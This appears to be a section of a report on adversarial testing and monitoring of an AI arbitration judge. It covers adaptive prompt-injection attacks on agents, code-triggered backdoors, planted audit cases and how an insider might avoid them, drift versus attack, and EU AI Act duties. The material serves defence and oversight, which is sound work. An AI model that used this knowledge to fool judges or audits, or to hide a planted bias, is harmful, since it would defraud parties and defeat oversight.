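Tests that only replay known attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described tests of an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while the best new attack the testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

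In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had reported attack success rates near zero. An operator should distrust any result that comes only from a fixed list of attacks, even though newer models resist better and neither experiment tested a judge.

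A tester on a daily fee earns the same whether or not they find anything, so they may stop once the easy attacks fail. The operator could pay a modest fee plus $10,000 for each distinct flaw. Paying for each wrong verdict would reward a tester for using the same trick 50 times. Anyone who can change the system should be ineligible for the reward, because they could plant a flaw and collect the money for finding it.

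### Testing the parts together

In the oven dispute, the image check, the fact form and the judge all worked as designed, and the wrong party still won. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the problem, so testers also need to run complete disputes, from filing to payment, on a copy of the system with fake money.

Full tests also show whether the defences fail together. If each of three defences stops 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get through. If the same 10% of attacks get past all three, the second and third defences add no protection.

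### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The last column of the table assumes that the true failure rate is at this limit.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
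|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once. The true rate could also be far below 1%, but 300 trials can't establish that.

The trials have to be independent. If testers try ten wordings of each of 30 attacks, and the wordings of an attack always succeed or fail together, they have run only 30 independent trials. If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, compared with about 1% for 300 independent trials. One failure in those 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. After fixing that flaw, the operator can't delete the result and report 299 clean trials. It needs a new set of tests because the fix may have changed how the system handles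 other files.

### Why the limit doesn't cover a determined attacker

The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Imagine 1,000 equally common types of document, one of which always fools the judge. The failure rate for a randomly chosen document is 0.1%, and 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing the bad type. The claim that the rate is below 1% is correct, but an attacker who can rehearse will find the bad type after about 500 attempts on average and can then win every time.

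More random tests help find a weakness like this, but they hardly help find a backdoor triggered by an eight-digit code. To guard against such a backdoor, the operator has to rely on controls over training and updates.

The operator can also measure how often a whole search succeeds, for example by hiring ten independent teams and giving each $100,000 to find an attack. If all ten fail, the chance that a similar team would succeed is probably below 26%. But an attacker with a 26% chance of gaining $10 million would expect $2.6 million, so ten failures don't rule out a profitable attack. Limiting how much an attacker can take before an audit may be a better use of the next $1 million than hiring ten more teams.

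### Watching the system in use

Tests before launch can't cover attacks that people invent later. Operators can keep checking after launch by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. If a corrupted judge decides 5% of cases wrongly, 20 planted cases a month have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong verdict in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. The method works only if the planted cases resemble the ones the attacker cares about. A judge that favours Northgate will decide them all correctly if none involves Northgate. Very few employees should know which cases are planted, or an insider could avoid tampering with them.

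The operator should rerun its reference cases after every update, and also every week even if there has been no known update, because a supplier may change a hosted model without notice. It should add each successful attack to these cases, so that rerunning them would reveal whether a later update had brought back an old weakness.

Win rates can reveal a persistent bias towards one side. The service decides about 830 cases a month, and chance typically moves the claimants' monthly win rate by about 1.7 percentage points, so a five-point rise is worth investigating. For a company with 40 cases a month, chance moves the rate by about eight points, so the operator needs to combine results over a year or two. Even if chance triggers an alarm only once in 370 checks, checking 200 companies every month would produce about six false alarms a year.

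The operator should also look for bets on its decisions and ask the exchanges to report unusual trading before a verdict, like the surge in bets on the Paris temperature.

Outsiders will find flaws that the hired testers missed. They need a rewards programme with a published contact, a separate system to test on and a promise that the operator won't sue them for testing in good faith. A party that finds a flaw during its own dispute may gain more by using it than by reporting it. The operator can offer that party the reward and send the case to a human arbitrator, so that reporting the flaw doesn't harm the party's chances.

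### Telling an attack from drift

A judge's results can also change without an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that outputs can change unexpectedly through deliberate or natural causes, either of which can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. A natural cause might be a new standard contract that the judge has never seen. This gradual or accidental loss of accuracy is called drift.

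| Question | More likely drift | More likely an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Both sides, in different cases | One party, law firm or group of bettors |
| When did it start? | When the law, the contracts or the mix of cases changed | After an unexplained edit, or when one party changed how it files |
| Which cases? | All cases of one type | Cases that share an odd detail, such as a code |
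| How much is at stake? | Any amount | Mostly large sums or close cases |
| What happens once an investigation becomes known? | The errors continue | The errors stop |

No single sign is conclusive. A careless update can favour builders by accident, and a patient attacker can spread its wins across several companies. If one law firm handled 11 of 12 suspicious awards, that is strong evidence, unless the investigators already suspected the firm and found the awards by searching its cases.

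The response shouldn't wait for proof of intent, because wrong awards harm the losing parties either way.

### Responding to a suspected compromise

Suppose the service finds on April 20 that an update installed 50 days earlier contains a planted bias.

1. **Freeze payouts.** The manager on call stops payments, but only in the affected category if the team can identify one, so that a false alarm doesn't halt everything.
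2. **Preserve the evidence.** The outside auditor copies the running model, its instructions, the logs and the submissions, and records their fingerprints. This has to happen before an engineer restores the last approved version, which could erase the proof. Nobody with access to the update should make the copies.
3. **Identify the affected cases.** The service decided about 1,370 cases in those 50 days. It runs all of them through the last approved version, which gives a different verdict in 90.
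4. **Rehear them.** Human arbitrators decide the 90 cases without seeing either verdict. They also rehear 100 of the other 1,280, chosen at random, because the older version may have the same flaw. If all 100 were right, up to about 3% of the 1,280, or 38 cases, could still be wrong.
5. **Tell the parties.** Both sides in all 1,370 cases learn what the service knows, what it is checking and when they will hear more. The notice can leave out technical details until the repair is in place.

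The service should start notifying people before step 4 is finished. In the United States, a party generally has three months after receiving an award to ask a court to set it aside, so the losers could miss that deadline during a long private investigation. The service's rules must also let it reopen cases after its system has been compromised, which goes well beyond the minor corrections that parties can request under the American Arbitration Association's rules for AI-led cases.

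A yearly drill can measure how long the freeze takes. Until the freeze takes effect, only the daily limit on payments contains the loss.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution.

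The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), published in May, include arbitration in the high-risk class when its result has legal effects for the parties, even if it binds only one of them. They give a system that drafts small-claims decisions for a court as an example of high-risk AI, and allow it no exemption. Voluntary mediation and software used by the parties' own lawyers fall outside the class.

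Software that only assigns cases to judges by specialisation or workload also escapes, even though an adversary could use it to pick a sympathetic judge. But the draft assesses combined systems as a whole, so an AI that both drafts awards and picks the reviewer would probably not escape.

In the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026), sixteen institutions, including the American Arbitration Association's international division, asked for a change to the duties. They want the duties to cover AI that a tribunal uses to decide cases, but not AI that an institution uses for administration. The distinction is reasonable, but it blurs when the institution supplies the model that drafts the award. In *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter* (2026), Appleton, an arbitration practitioner who also teaches at New York Law School, supports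 keeping arbitration in the high-risk class.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private service that launches in Europe before the deadline therefore has a reason to put off major improvements.

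Article 15 of the Act contains the main security duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions for use must state the accuracy figures. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

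According to *AI contracts*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. That phrase clearly covers a hacker, but it may not cover a party entitled to file documents or an employee entitled to edit the judge's instructions. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

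The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and the technical standards that should supply the details are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) explains that organisations using a high-risk system will have to monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents. In consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to a separate EU directive require that the parties be told about automated decision-making and give them a right to request human review of the outcome.

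### NIST's catalogue of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a voluntary reference that classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its categories include data poisoning, supply-chain attacks and indirect prompt injection, so operators can use it to check whether their tests have missed a whole category. It also describes the limits of known defences. Neither it nor the AI Act specifies how many clean trials are enough for an arbitration service.

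### What operators publish

The main page for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator advertises savings in cost and time but gives no error rate or attack test results. The association's video series mentions "rigorous testing" and evaluations of reliability and potential bias. According to Akin Gump, construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during repeated rounds of testing. Such feedback is useful for finding honest errors, but it isn't the same as paying people to try to cheat the system.

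Aceris Law's *AI Construction Arbitrator* (2025), written before the launch, objected that the association's assurances rested largely on institutional confidence rather than independent scrutiny. In February 2026, Akin Gump was still waiting for more reliable data on what users thought of the quality of the awards.

The association may have done more testing than it has published, and it has good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret. But it could publish how many attacks were tried, who tried them, what share changed a verdict and which version was tested, and doing so would not help an attacker much. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish attack success rates for their general models.

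### Whether to automate

An operator should compare the tested system with the manual procedure that would realistically be used instead. Human arbitrators also miss forgeries and sometimes take bribes, so testers should attack that procedure as well. The operator also has to consider how much an attacker could take without being detected and whether anyone could reverse the loss.

An automated system can reasonably decide small claims without a human if audits are frequent and the law permits it, because the losses are limited and an appeal can correct many of them. Aceris Law notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt require arbitrators to be natural persons.

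A $50 million escrow account makes a far more expensive attack worthwhile. The operator can automate instalments that are smaller than the cost of stealing them and have people approve the rest.

Testing a treaty monitor poses an additional problem, because a government whose testers find a way to fool the monitor may keep the method secret for later use. Each state can therefore trust only the results of its own testers, who may be less skilled than its rival's. A false alarm could also start a conflict that no appeal would reverse.

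| System | Evidence required | Residual risk | Automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-claims arbitrator, up to $20,000 a case | 3,000 varied, independent trials of the whole system without a failure; a failed search by adaptive testers; monthly audits | A reusable trick wins many cases before an audit finds it | Fully up to $1,000 where the law allows, with human review on request; partly above that |
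| Escrow contract holding $50 million | Independent sources for each fact; failed attacks by testers with insider and supplier access; a successful freeze drill | Thieves deceive or bribe enough approvers to release a large payment | Partly: automatic checks and small instalments, with people from separate organisations approving the rest |
| Treaty monitor | Joint inspection of randomly chosen copies; attacks by each state's own testers; sensors that each side can check | A state hides a violation, fakes one or keeps a flaw secret | Partly for detection and alerts; not at all for sanctions or military responses |
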